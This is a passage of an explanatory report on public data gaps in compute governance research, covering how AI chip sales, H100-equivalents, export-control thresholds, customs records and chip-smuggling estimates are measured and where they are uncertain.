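# Public data gaps in empirical compute governance research

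## What does compute governance research need to measure?

Compute governance means overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing hardware it depends on. Building and running the most advanced AI models takes very large numbers of specialized chips. These chips are physical goods, designed by a few companies and housed in buildings that use a great deal of electricity, so governments can count, license or restrict them more easily than software or ideas. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) adds that regulators often depend on what AI companies report about themselves, and that the companies supplying the computing power could provide a second source of information.

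Empirical compute governance research tries to establish how many AI chips exist, where they are, who controls them and what they are used for. Companies and governments publish little of this information, so researchers mostly estimate it. "Compute" can mean either computing capacity or the amount of computation performed, and an estimate of one can be badly misleading about the other.

### Chips, clusters and FLOP

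An AI chip is a processor built or mainly sold for training and running AI models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) decides whether an unfamiliar chip counts by looking for features such as support for the low-precision number formats common in AI, circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, and memory fast enough to keep those circuits supplied with data.

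An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. Training passes large amounts of data through the model and adjusts the parameters a little each time. Inference means running the trained model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Both consist mostly of multiplications and additions, each of which is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Researchers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

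One chip would take far too long to train a large model, so companies network many chips into a cluster. Colossus, a cluster belonging to the AI company xAI, was the largest that Pilz and colleagues knew of in March 2025. It had 200,000 chips and a peak performance of 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. No cluster sustains its peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The share of the peak that a workload achieves is its utilization, and the work done in a training run is therefore:

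training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Suppose a 10^25 FLOP training run on Colossus reaches 40% utilization (an illustrative assumption). The cluster then performs 8 × 10^19 operations per second and finishes in 125,000 seconds, or about 35 hours. At 20% utilization, the same run takes 70 hours. Someone who knew the exact chips and dates, but not the utilization, would still be unsure of the training compute by a factor of two.

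### H100-equivalents

Counting chips is a poor way to compare fleets, because a new chip can do many times the work of an old one. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware and models, converts fleets into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100. It takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides that by the H100's figure, and multiplies by the number of chips:

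H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit performance of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit performance of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). A fleet of one million TPUv7s and one million H100s therefore has two million chips but about 3.3 million H100e. These figures use "dense" performance, which excludes the higher speeds that vendors advertise for calculations in which a chip can skip zeros. For older chips with no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses 16-bit performance instead.

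The H100-equivalent (H100e) doesn't account for memory. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100e because it has the same peak performance as the H100, but it has more memory and reads from it faster. Inference speed is often limited by how quickly a chip can read the model's parameters from memory, so an H200 can serve more customers than an H100.

H100e also doesn't account for networking. A hundred thousand H100e in one cluster count the same as a hundred thousand spread over a hundred unconnected sites, though only the cluster suits a single very large training run. Nor does the unit account for utilization. It is based on peak performance, so a chip waiting in a warehouse counts as much as one running day and night. H100e works well for adding up capacity across different chips, but it is a weak guide to how much work a fleet does and a weaker guide to what kind of work it does.

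### What three kinds of rule need to know

Different policies depend on different numbers. Export controls on chips initially depended on the destination and the buyer. The United States has progressively tightened its controls on advanced chips since October 2022 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), until November 2026 a seller needed a license to ship advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to ship them anywhere for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries.

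That left open the case of a Chinese company that rents computing power in someone else's data center abroad without taking delivery of any chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, addressed this case in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since November 19, 2026. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will give such companies access to a "significant volume" of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP).

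The agency calculates TPP by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers involved. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 16,000 TPP, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) credits the same figure to the news site TechCrunch. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers. Applying the rule therefore requires knowing where the chips are, who uses them, how much computing they use and for what.

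A training-compute threshold depends on how much computation was used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, regardless of where the chips are or who owns them. The model's provider then has extra duties. At 40% utilization, 750 H100s would need about 13 months to perform 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. A Chinese company could therefore stay just under the American limit and still cross the European threshold by training a model for longer than that.

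Customer-identification rules concern the user alone. They are modeled on the "know your customer" checks that banks routinely carry out. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers who rent raw computing capacity. The text is in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. It would require a provider to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses from which it connects. If the customer is a company, the provider would also have to identify its beneficial owners, including anyone who holds at least 25% of it. AGORA lists the rule as proposed and not enacted.

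### Following one batch of chips

Imagine a batch of 10,000 AI chips. A researcher who wanted to know everything relevant about it would ask for six facts.

| Fact | Question about the batch | Who knows at first hand |
|---|---|---|
| Number made | How many working chips came out of production? | The chip's designer and manufacturers |
| Destination | To which company and country did the seller ship them? | The seller |
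| Location | In which data center do they run now? | The data center's operator |
| Owner | Which company controls them? | The owner and its business partners |
| User | Who runs software on them? | The cloud provider or reseller |
| Workload | Are they training, serving customers or doing something else, and how much? | The user and, in part, the cloud provider |

The batch starts at a foundry, a factory that makes chips to another company's design. A packaging company then assembles the finished parts, and at this point several companies have a record of how many were made. The designer next sells the chips, often to a firm that builds them into servers. Epoch AI points out that chip vendors record revenue when they deliver to this immediate customer, which may not intend to use the chips itself. The first recorded destination can therefore be a server factory in a country where the chips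 stay only briefly. Delivery to the final customer takes longer, and installation can add weeks or months, during which the chips are counted as sold but are not yet in use.

Once the servers reach a data center, their location doesn't establish who owns them, because a company may keep its chips in a building that belongs to someone else. Ownership can also be unclear. Some data centers belong to joint ventures between a technology company and outside investors, and Epoch AI informally assigns their chips to the company that seems to control them. When an AI developer rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch AI counts them under the cloud company. This convention is reasonable, but it means that a developer that rents all its chips is listed as owning none.

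Suppose a Singaporean company buys the 10,000 chips, installs them in Malaysia and rents them to an AI developer in China. A table of "AI chips by country" could correctly list them under Singapore by owner, Malaysia by location or China by user. The example is invented but plausible. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how, in the mid-2020s, Chinese firms that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips appeared to be free to rent time on them elsewhere, while neighboring countries built data centers to meet the demand.

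Data on users may also need to distinguish the customer who runs the software from the company that gets the model. The law firm Holland & Knight notes in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) that the American rule also applies to a data center whose customer is not Chinese but trains models for a Chinese company.

Workload is the hardest of the six to observe from outside. Heim and colleagues think that cloud providers could probably use billing records and basic technical data they already have to distinguish large-scale training from inference and measure how much computing a job used. They do not think a provider can currently check what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. So even if every cloud company cooperated fully, some information about workloads would still have to come from the customers.

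### Three kinds of gap

When one of the six facts is missing from public view, it matters why, because the remedies differ.

Sometimes nobody has recorded the fact. While preparing its customer-identification proposal, the Commerce Department asked what cloud companies collect before opening an account. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) reports that they collect no uniform set of data, though they normally require an email address and a method of payment. The agency also warned that foreign resellers of American cloud services might not track identity at all. If the Chinese developer in the example had gone through such a reseller, there might be no record naming it as the user for a court or a researcher to obtain. Somebody would have to start keeping that record, which may require rewriting contracts. *New US Export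 Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that existing agreements may not give suppliers the information they now need about their customers' customers.

More often a company has the information but does not publish it, as with cloud providers' billing records and chip vendors' shipment records. It helps to distinguish data that anyone can read from data that analysts sell and data that only regulators hold. Pilz and colleagues mention a model of the world's data centers built by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which is not open to public analysis. Regulators receive other data through mandatory reports. Under the November 2026 rule, for example, a seller that ships chips without a license to American-headquartered companies in Malaysia and four other countries must file monthly reports listing the parties, product, quantity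 and date.

Some public data also depends on paid data. Epoch AI publishes its estimates for free but relies heavily on the research that analysts choose to share, and it cautions readers not to treat its work as a substitute for the analysts' full product. Two public estimates that agree may both come from the same paid report, in which case their agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

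The remaining kind of gap is the easiest to overlook because the facts are public, but they come in forms that are hard to combine. Epoch AI's chip ownership figures don't include the chips' locations. Its list of large data centers does give locations, but covers only a minority of the estimated world total. The ownership figures are based mostly on vendors' revenue, so they can include a chip months before it is in use. Units can also differ, as Pilz and colleagues report their main trends in 16-bit performance, while Epoch AI's H100e uses 8-bit.

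Accurate totals by owner and by country may not show whose chips are in which country. Suppose that companies A and B each own 100,000 H100e, that countries X and Y each host 100,000 H100e, and that there are no other owners or hosts. Even if all four totals are public and exact, company A could have all its chips in X, all of them in Y, or any split between the two, with company B's chips making up the rest of each country's total. Only a source that gives both the owner and the location of the same chips can narrow this range.

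## How many AI chips are sold?

Chip companies report their revenue every quarter, but they rarely report how many AI chips they sold. Nvidia, the largest seller, reports revenue for its data-center business, which Converge Digest put at $51.2 billion for the quarter to October 2025. Nvidia occasionally gives revenue for a single product. According to TrendForce, its finance chief, Colette Kress, said the H20, a weakened chip made for the Chinese market, brought in $50 million in one quarter. AMD, a rival chip designer, reports combined revenue for its AI chips and ordinary server processors. Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it buys, and the main evidence on Huawei's output comes from outsiders' estimates.

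Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is a free database that fills these gaps with estimates for each chip model and quarter. It covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. Other designers, including Meta, Microsoft, Intel and several startups, probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. The database is meant to count chips that a seller has delivered, whether or not anyone has switched them on. Most of its 90% intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate, so an estimate of 100,000 chips would typically have an interval of 67,000 to 150,000.

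### Nvidia, from revenue to chips

The Nvidia estimate starts with the company's data-center revenue, which Nvidia divides into "compute" and "networking". Epoch AI excludes networking, which covers the cables and switches that connect chips. Compute revenue was $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023, $38.9 billion the next year and $102.3 billion the year after. It was another $111.0 billion in the nine months to October 2025. A little of this money comes from software and cloud services, so Epoch AI treats 95% to 99% of it as hardware sales.

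Epoch AI then divides each quarter's revenue among chip models. Nvidia doesn't publish a regular breakdown, but its executives give many clues when they discuss results with investors. For example, they said that Blackwell, the chip generation after the H100's Hopper, brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and made up "nearly 70%" of compute revenue the next quarter. Where there are no clues, Epoch AI simplifies by grouping the H200 with the H100 and rounding sales of the L40, a lesser data-center chip, down to zero.

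Nvidia doesn't publish current list prices either, so the third step relies on press reports and analysts. In March 2024 the broadcaster CNBC reported that analysts put the H100 at $25,000 to $40,000. That September SemiAnalysis told the *Financial Times* that Nvidia was selling it for $20,000 to $23,000. Some of the disagreement is about what the price includes. According to one cost breakdown, a complete server with eight H100s sells for about 38% more than the eight chips alone, but other companies, such as Dell, assemble most of these servers and collect that extra money themselves. Epoch AI settled on these ranges:

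| Chip | Assumed price per chip |
|---|---|
| A100 (before Hopper) | $10,000–15,000 |
| H100 and H200 (Hopper), 2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100 and H200 (Hopper), 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
| H20 (Hopper, for China), 2024 | $10,000–15,000 |
| B200 (Blackwell), in a GB200 system | $33,000–42,000 |
| B300 (Blackwell), in a GB300 system | $38,000–49,000 |

The last step is to divide Nvidia's Blackwell revenue of $11 billion by the price of $33,000 to $42,000 per chip, which gives sales of between 262,000 and 333,000 Blackwells in the quarter to January 2025. About 70% of that fiscal quarter fell in 2024. Epoch AI, which converts fiscal quarters to calendar quarters by spreading sales evenly over time, listed about 201,000 Blackwells for the last three months of 2024.

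Much of the uncertainty comes from price. For the third quarter of 2024, the same table gives 791,000 H100s and H200s, with a 90% interval of 676,000 to 930,000, or about 17% either way. This interval is much tighter than is typical for the database.

### Checking the model against Nvidia's own count

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips through October 2025, excluding China, for a total of $100 billion, or $25,000 each. He also gave a figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but he was counting each die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, as a GPU. Each Blackwell chip contains two dies, so his figure amounts to 3 million chips.

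Epoch AI's model gave about 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells over the same period. The Hopper figure seems consistent with Huang's 4 million, since he could easily have rounded down in a speech. The revenue is harder to reconcile with his figure. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to Hopper. At $25,000 per chip, that would pay for 5 million chips, which Huang is unlikely to have rounded to 4 million. At $30,000, it would pay for 4.2 million. Epoch AI therefore leans towards the higher price, though some of the $126 billion may have come from servers, software or L40s.

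Epoch AI's Hopper estimate also agrees with Huang's statement partly because Epoch AI adjusted it to match. In January 2026 Epoch AI found an error in its code that had made 2024 and 2025 prices higher than intended. Correcting the error raised the estimate above the number of Hoppers Nvidia had apparently sold, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions and ended up with almost the same total as before. That was a sensible use of new information, but it means the estimate can't independently confirm Huang's statement.

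The Blackwell figure is a better test, and the model's estimate is about 15% too low. Rounding doesn't explain this, because 2.54 million chips contain about 5.1 million dies, not 6 million. Epoch AI suggests that it may have credited some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, which would explain why its Hopper count is high and its Blackwell count is low. But this probably accounts for only part of the Blackwell shortfall, because the 300,000 surplus Hoppers are worth about $8 billion at Epoch AI's prices, enough to pay for only about half of the 460,000 missing Blackwells.

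Alternatively, the assumed prices may be too high, perhaps because Nvidia sold more of the cheaper Blackwell versions than Epoch AI assumes. Multiplying the model's Blackwell counts by the middle of each price range gives revenue of about $100 billion. If that revenue came from 3 million chips, the average price would be about $33,000, the bottom of the range for the cheaper of the two systems. Epoch AI has not resolved the discrepancy, which is small by the standards of this field. Outsiders also know more about Nvidia than about any other company.

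### Companies that disclose less

For AMD, even the revenue from AI chips is uncertain. The company said that these chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but it doesn't regularly report that revenue separately from its other data-center products. Epoch AI assumes that AI chips made up between 25% and 40% of data-center revenue in the second quarter of 2025, which puts AI chip revenue for the quarter between $0.8 billion and $1.3 billion. Estimating the number of chips sold also requires assumptions about prices.

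Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, a chip company that handles part of the design and places the manufacturing orders. Broadcom reported about $20 billion of AI chip revenue for its 2025 fiscal year. Its executives said that about 65% of this, or $13 billion, came from custom processors and the rest from networking products. Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of the $13 billion to Google.

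To turn that spending into chips, it needs a price that neither company publishes. It adds up the estimated cost of a TPU's silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, and then allows for Broadcom's profit margin:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Epoch AI estimates that a TPUv7 costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make and that the seller's margin is 50% to 65%. If the chip costs $5,000 to make, Google pays $10,000 at a 50% margin and about $14,300 at a 65% margin, so the same budget buys 43% more chips at the lower margin. Other analysts estimate that the TPUv7's price is between $8,000 and $13,000.

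The mix of chip models matters even more for estimates of computing power. In January 2026, after feedback from experts, Epoch AI revised its view of Broadcom's margins and of how quickly Google's suppliers had moved to newer TPUs. This raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by 5% and of their total computing power by 36%.

Broadcom's revenue has since become harder to interpret because analysts now have to split it among several growing customers. Its AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in the fiscal quarter that ended in summer 2026, according to the investor site TIKR. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has started shipping OpenAI's first chip, and Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* also mentions custom chips for Meta and TPUs for the AI company Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* nevertheless estimates that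 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e.

The clearest example of an estimate that went wrong is the one for Amazon's Trainium2 chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million of them by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. The estimate started from two large data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic, where satellite images and company statements suggested about 1.3 million chips. The paper judged that these sites held about half of all Trainium2s. A note in Epoch AI's database described its staff as "relatively confident" that the total exceeded 2 million.

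In February 2026 Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million chips. Both steps of the earlier estimate had inflated the total. Epoch AI now thinks the two sites held about 1 million chips at the end of 2025, which would be nearly three-quarters of Amazon's total instead of half. Even with those corrections, a calculation that ignores Amazon's announcement still gives 1.9 million. Epoch AI has adopted Amazon's figure, though Amazon said only that the chips had "landed", which could mean they were running or had just arrived.

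### Huawei and Cambricon

Epoch AI has no revenue figures for Huawei's chips, so it bases its Huawei numbers on other analysts' estimates. Huawei's main AI chips in recent years have been the Ascend 910B and the newer, more powerful 910C. Most estimates of 910B output in 2024 fall between 400,000 and 450,000, although the *Financial Times* reported only 200,000.

The estimates for 2025 differ much more. SemiAnalysis and the brokerage Bernstein differ mainly over which model Huawei produced. Bloomberg reported a figure for the 910C alone, and the US Commerce Department gave a total far below the others. The last column of the table converts each estimate to H100 equivalents (H100e) using the rates implied by Epoch AI's figures, about 0.35 H100e for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C.

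| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total chips | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 550,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | 300,000 | not given | 230,000 (910C only) |
| US Commerce Department | not given | not given | 200,000 | 150,000 at most |

The highest total is four times the lowest. Some of that gap may exist because the estimates define the chips they count differently. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, whereas Huawei had been relying on imported memory and on silicon from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

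Epoch AI estimates about 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs, staying close to SemiAnalysis's figures because that firm gave far more detail than the others. This is equivalent to 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. The interval is too narrow to take at face value, since even Bernstein's figure falls outside it. In its database, Epoch AI describes the intervals on Huawei's unit counts as "relatively unprincipled" and warns readers not to take them too literally.

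Cambricon is much smaller, but it trades on the Shanghai stock market and publishes an annual report. The company sold 117,436 chips in 2025, including some small, cheap ones for use outside data centers. Epoch AI estimated the number of these smaller chips by dividing their revenue, 3.39 million yuan, by an assumed price of 471 yuan, which gave about 7,200. That leaves about 110,000 units of the Siyuan 590, the company's main AI chip.

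The 471-yuan price for the cheap chips is unreliable because its calculation treats the number of chips made in 2024 as the number of Siyuan 590s sold, but halving the price would only lower the 2025 estimate to about 103,000 chips. The Siyuan 590's speed is a bigger source of uncertainty. Epoch AI uses a reported speed that makes each chip worth 0.26 H100e, while another published figure implies about a third more. Cambricon's 2025 sales were therefore worth either 29,000 or 39,000 H100e, depending on which speed is used.

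### Checking against memory, packaging and wafers

Researchers can also test a sales estimate by checking whether suppliers could have produced enough parts. A factory makes the logic dies, which do the calculations, on round slices of silicon called wafers. A packaging plant then mounts the dies next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that feeds them data. TSMC calls its version of this packaging CoWoS. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a second dataset, which estimates how much of the world's supply of each part went into chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in each quarter of 2024 and 2025.

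An estimate of AI chip sales must be too high if those chips would need more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than the industry had produced. A million H200s, for example, need 141 million gigabytes of HBM, at 141 gigabytes each. An estimate that leaves some HBM unused isn't necessarily too low, because the rest might have gone to another company or into storage. The scarcest part provides the most useful limit, since buyers leave little of it idle. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a March 2026 finding that packaging and HBM, not logic dies, were the bottlenecks in 2025.

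This kind of evidence would have helped estimate Amazon's chip production. Early in 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast production of 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2s that year. You et al. cited the forecast but thought it "now looks like an underestimate" because it conflicted with their count from the two data centers. Amazon's announcement showed that the packaging figures had been the better guide.

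The components dataset covers only the four American designers, so it can't settle the argument about Huawei. It also depends on outside estimates of total supply. If analysts have misjudged how much HBM the memory companies make, a sales estimate can pass the test and still be wrong.

### What paid research adds

Firms such as SemiAnalysis sell detailed models of chip production to investors and companies. Their main advantage is early information from the supply chain. SemiAnalysis says it told clients in August 2025 about large increases in TPU orders for 2026, and in September named Anthropic as a buyer of at least 1 million TPUs. Anthropic and Google confirmed the deal in October. Someone relying on Broadcom's published revenue would not have seen the increase until the chips shipped.

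Outsiders can't tell how typical this success was, because companies advertise the forecasts that came true and only clients can look up the rest. The models behind the forecasts are also private, so when SemiAnalysis and Bernstein disagree about Huawei, outsiders can't trace the disagreement to a particular assumption.

SemiAnalysis is one of Epoch AI's sources for the prices of the H100 and GB200, the cost of Trainium2, and Huawei's output. Epoch AI also measured an image of a SemiAnalysis chart to learn how Trainium production had grown over time. The chart showed relative growth but not the number of chips.

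### The world total

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put its first published total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the figures came out on January 8, 2026, and that the chips would need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City consumes. By May 2026, Epoch AI had raised the total to about 20 million H100e, of which more than 10 million came from 2025 sales.

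Epoch AI's methodology gives no interval for the 20 million. If every chip estimate were wrong by a factor of 1.5 in the same direction, the true total could be from 13 to 30 million. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because some errors cancel out and most of the computing power comes from Nvidia, for which the estimates are best. Voronoi's *Ranked* puts Nvidia's sales in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100e, or 65.5% of the total for the companies it includes. Google follows with 976,000, then AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and Huawei with 132,000. A fourfold error in Huawei's figure would therefore change the world total by less than 10%, although it would greatly change an assessment of China's chip industry.

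The 20 million figure covers sales only up to the end of 2025. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6-fold in 2023. Voronoi's figures imply that companies sold about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, companies sold about 22 million more in the first nine months of 2026, for a total of roughly 40 million by the end of September. This extrapolation will be too high if growth has slowed. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

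### From chips sold to chips in use

Because chip sales are growing rapidly, the delay between sale and use matters. The last quarter of 2025 accounted for more than a fifth of the 20 million H100e ever sold. If chips typically took three months to install, more than a fifth of the world's AI computing power would have been waiting to be installed at the end of that year. Three months is only an illustration, as the real delay varies between data centers.

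Sales figures leave out unsold chips. Cambricon made 127,673 chips in 2025, about 10,000 more than it sold. New products can also take time to show up in revenue. Epoch AI noted in October 2026 that Nvidia had recently started shipping Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, but had recorded no Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July.

Old chips cause the opposite problem. Epoch AI thinks AI chips probably last three to six years, but its total still includes chips that have failed or been retired. So far this hardly affects the world total. The entries for 2022 and 2023 in Epoch AI's database add up to about 1.6 million H100e, so even if all those chips were gone, the 20 million would shrink by only 8%. Retirement matters much more for a company or country that bought most of its chips in those years. Correcting for it would require knowing who bought the chips and where they went,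 which revenue figures don't include.

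## Which countries do the chips reach?

The invoice addresses in a chip company's accounts are often not where the chips end up. A single order can involve a factory in Taiwan, a server assembler in Mexico, a purchasing office in Singapore and a data center in Texas. The first buyer is often a server assembler, so the company that finally runs the chips may be one or two sales further on.

The record of each border crossing also leaves out the one before it. Business Today's *AI boom widens US trade deficit by $200 billion* reports that Mexico supplies roughly a quarter of American imports of AI-related goods, a category that also includes power and cooling equipment. If a Mexican plant builds Taiwanese chips into a server, American import records will list the server as coming from Mexico.

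### Billed in Singapore, shipped elsewhere

According to Fortune (2025), customers who listed Singapore as their billing location accounted for about 18% of Nvidia's revenue, but both Nvidia and Singapore's government said that shipments to the country accounted for 1% to 2%. Goods worth at least 16% of Nvidia's revenue, or nearly 90% of the amount billed to Singapore, therefore went elsewhere.

The 18% reflects where companies put their purchasing offices. Reading it as Singapore's share of the chips would overstate that share by a factor of 9 to 18. The two percentages don't show where the other $16 worth went. Nvidia's geographic totals would be the same whether an American cloud company used its Singapore office to buy servers for Europe or a smuggler used a Singaporean shell company to buy servers for China. Sorting the revenue by customers' headquarters wouldn't locate the chips either.

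Shipping records are a better guide, but sellers depend on buyers to tell them who the final users will be. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about this. Fortune put the transactions at around $390 million.

### What customs records count

Customs agencies record goods as they cross a border, regardless of who pays for them, so their figures more closely track where the chips physically go. Most countries classify goods with the Harmonized System, an international list of product codes. It has no code for AI chips, so researchers use the closest available codes.

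| Code | What it covers | AI goods it may include | What else falls under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units for computers | AI servers | Ordinary servers and other computers |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Some server equipment | A wide range of computer hardware |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | Boards carrying AI chips | Motherboards, cases, gaming graphics cards |
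| 8542.31 | Processor and controller chips | Unmounted AI chips | Chips for phones, cars and appliances |

The broader heading 8471 also includes laptops, so figures for the whole heading are even harder to interpret.

*AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data service OEC, uses code 8542.31 as a proxy for AI chips and puts world imports at $304 billion in 2023. Nvidia, by far the largest seller of AI chips, earned $38.9 billion from data-center computing hardware in the fiscal year that covered most of 2023. Most of the trade under this code must therefore be in other products.

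Trade data also count some chips more than once because they cross more than one border. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, notes that United Nations data treat Hong Kong and China as separate customs areas, so a chip sent from one to the other counts as an export.

The code also doesn't cover all chip imports. AEI reasons that the United States must import around 15% of world chip production, because it uses about a quarter of the world's chips and makes about 10%. World chip exports were about $800 billion in 2023, yet the United States reported importing only $40 billion. Many of the missing chips presumably arrived inside servers, phones and other finished products, which have their own codes.

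Taiwan's exports to Malaysia show how much a researcher can learn from such figures. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Its article *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* cited the same Taiwanese trade agency for an April figure of $2.74 billion, but described the goods as GPUs. If the whole April total had been spent on Nvidia's GB200 racks, at roughly $50,000 per chip, it would have bought about 55,000 chips.

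These figures show that Taiwan shipped a lot of computing hardware to Malaysia and that the trade grew very quickly, but not how much of the hardware was AI chips or whether it stayed there. TrendForce noted at the time that the final destination was unclear. Malaysia was building many data centers, but it was also assembling servers for other countries. TrendForce reported that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn had a rack-assembly plant in the state of Johor, and that Super Micro's new capacity there could produce up to 5,000 server racks a month. Hardware that entered Malaysia could therefore be legally exported again.

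Customs figures are least reliable for goods someone wants to hide. In October 2026, Malaysian officers intercepted 30 AI servers, worth about $12.2 million, at the country's main airport. The Associated Press's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that they were falsely declared as electrical components and lacked the re-export permit that Malaysia introduced in 2025. If the officers had let the shipment through, a researcher adding up trade recorded under server codes would have missed it.

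Customs records can still support broad comparisons. In October 2026, Epoch AI combined them with domestic production figures to estimate where AI computing power has gone since 2022. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, quotes yearly figures from the same work. The American share was between 60% and 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025, and 78% in the first half of 2026.

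China received about 18% of the chips by number but less than 10% of the computing power, because its chips are less powerful on average. The seven-to-one gap between the two countries could remain even if the codes contain large errors. The estimate of China's share is less certain, because the share is small and smugglers have a strong incentive to mislabel their shipments.

### Smuggling into China

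Nobody keeps a full count of smuggled chips, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. The two main estimates have headline figures of about 140,000 chips and about 660,000 H100e. They measure different things over different periods, and the disagreement between them is much smaller than it seems.

The first covers 2024 only and comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report draws on investigations by six news outlets. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, and another arranged a $103 million order.

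The CNAS researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers mentioned their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and card listings about 400. These averages implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls the listings patchy and probably unreliable. Several brokers may advertise the same chips, and some may advertise chips they only hope to obtain.

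CNAS simulated two smuggling routes for its estimate. In one, shell companies buy fairly small batches from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, buy chips in bulk from server builders or chip makers, and re-export some of them. The simulation repeatedly drew random values for uncertain inputs, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, to produce a range of possible totals. The median was about 140,000 chips, and the 90% interval ran from about 17,000 to 772,000, a 45-fold range.

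Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers 2024 and 2025. It estimates the total twice, once from chips that went missing outside China and once from chips on sale inside the country.

The first of these calculations starts with a list of alleged cases, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly 90% of the computing power. In the larger, which involves about 141,000 H100e, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. They explicitly allege in the indictment that $510 million worth reached China, but Epoch AI thinks other passages imply that at least half of the full amount did.

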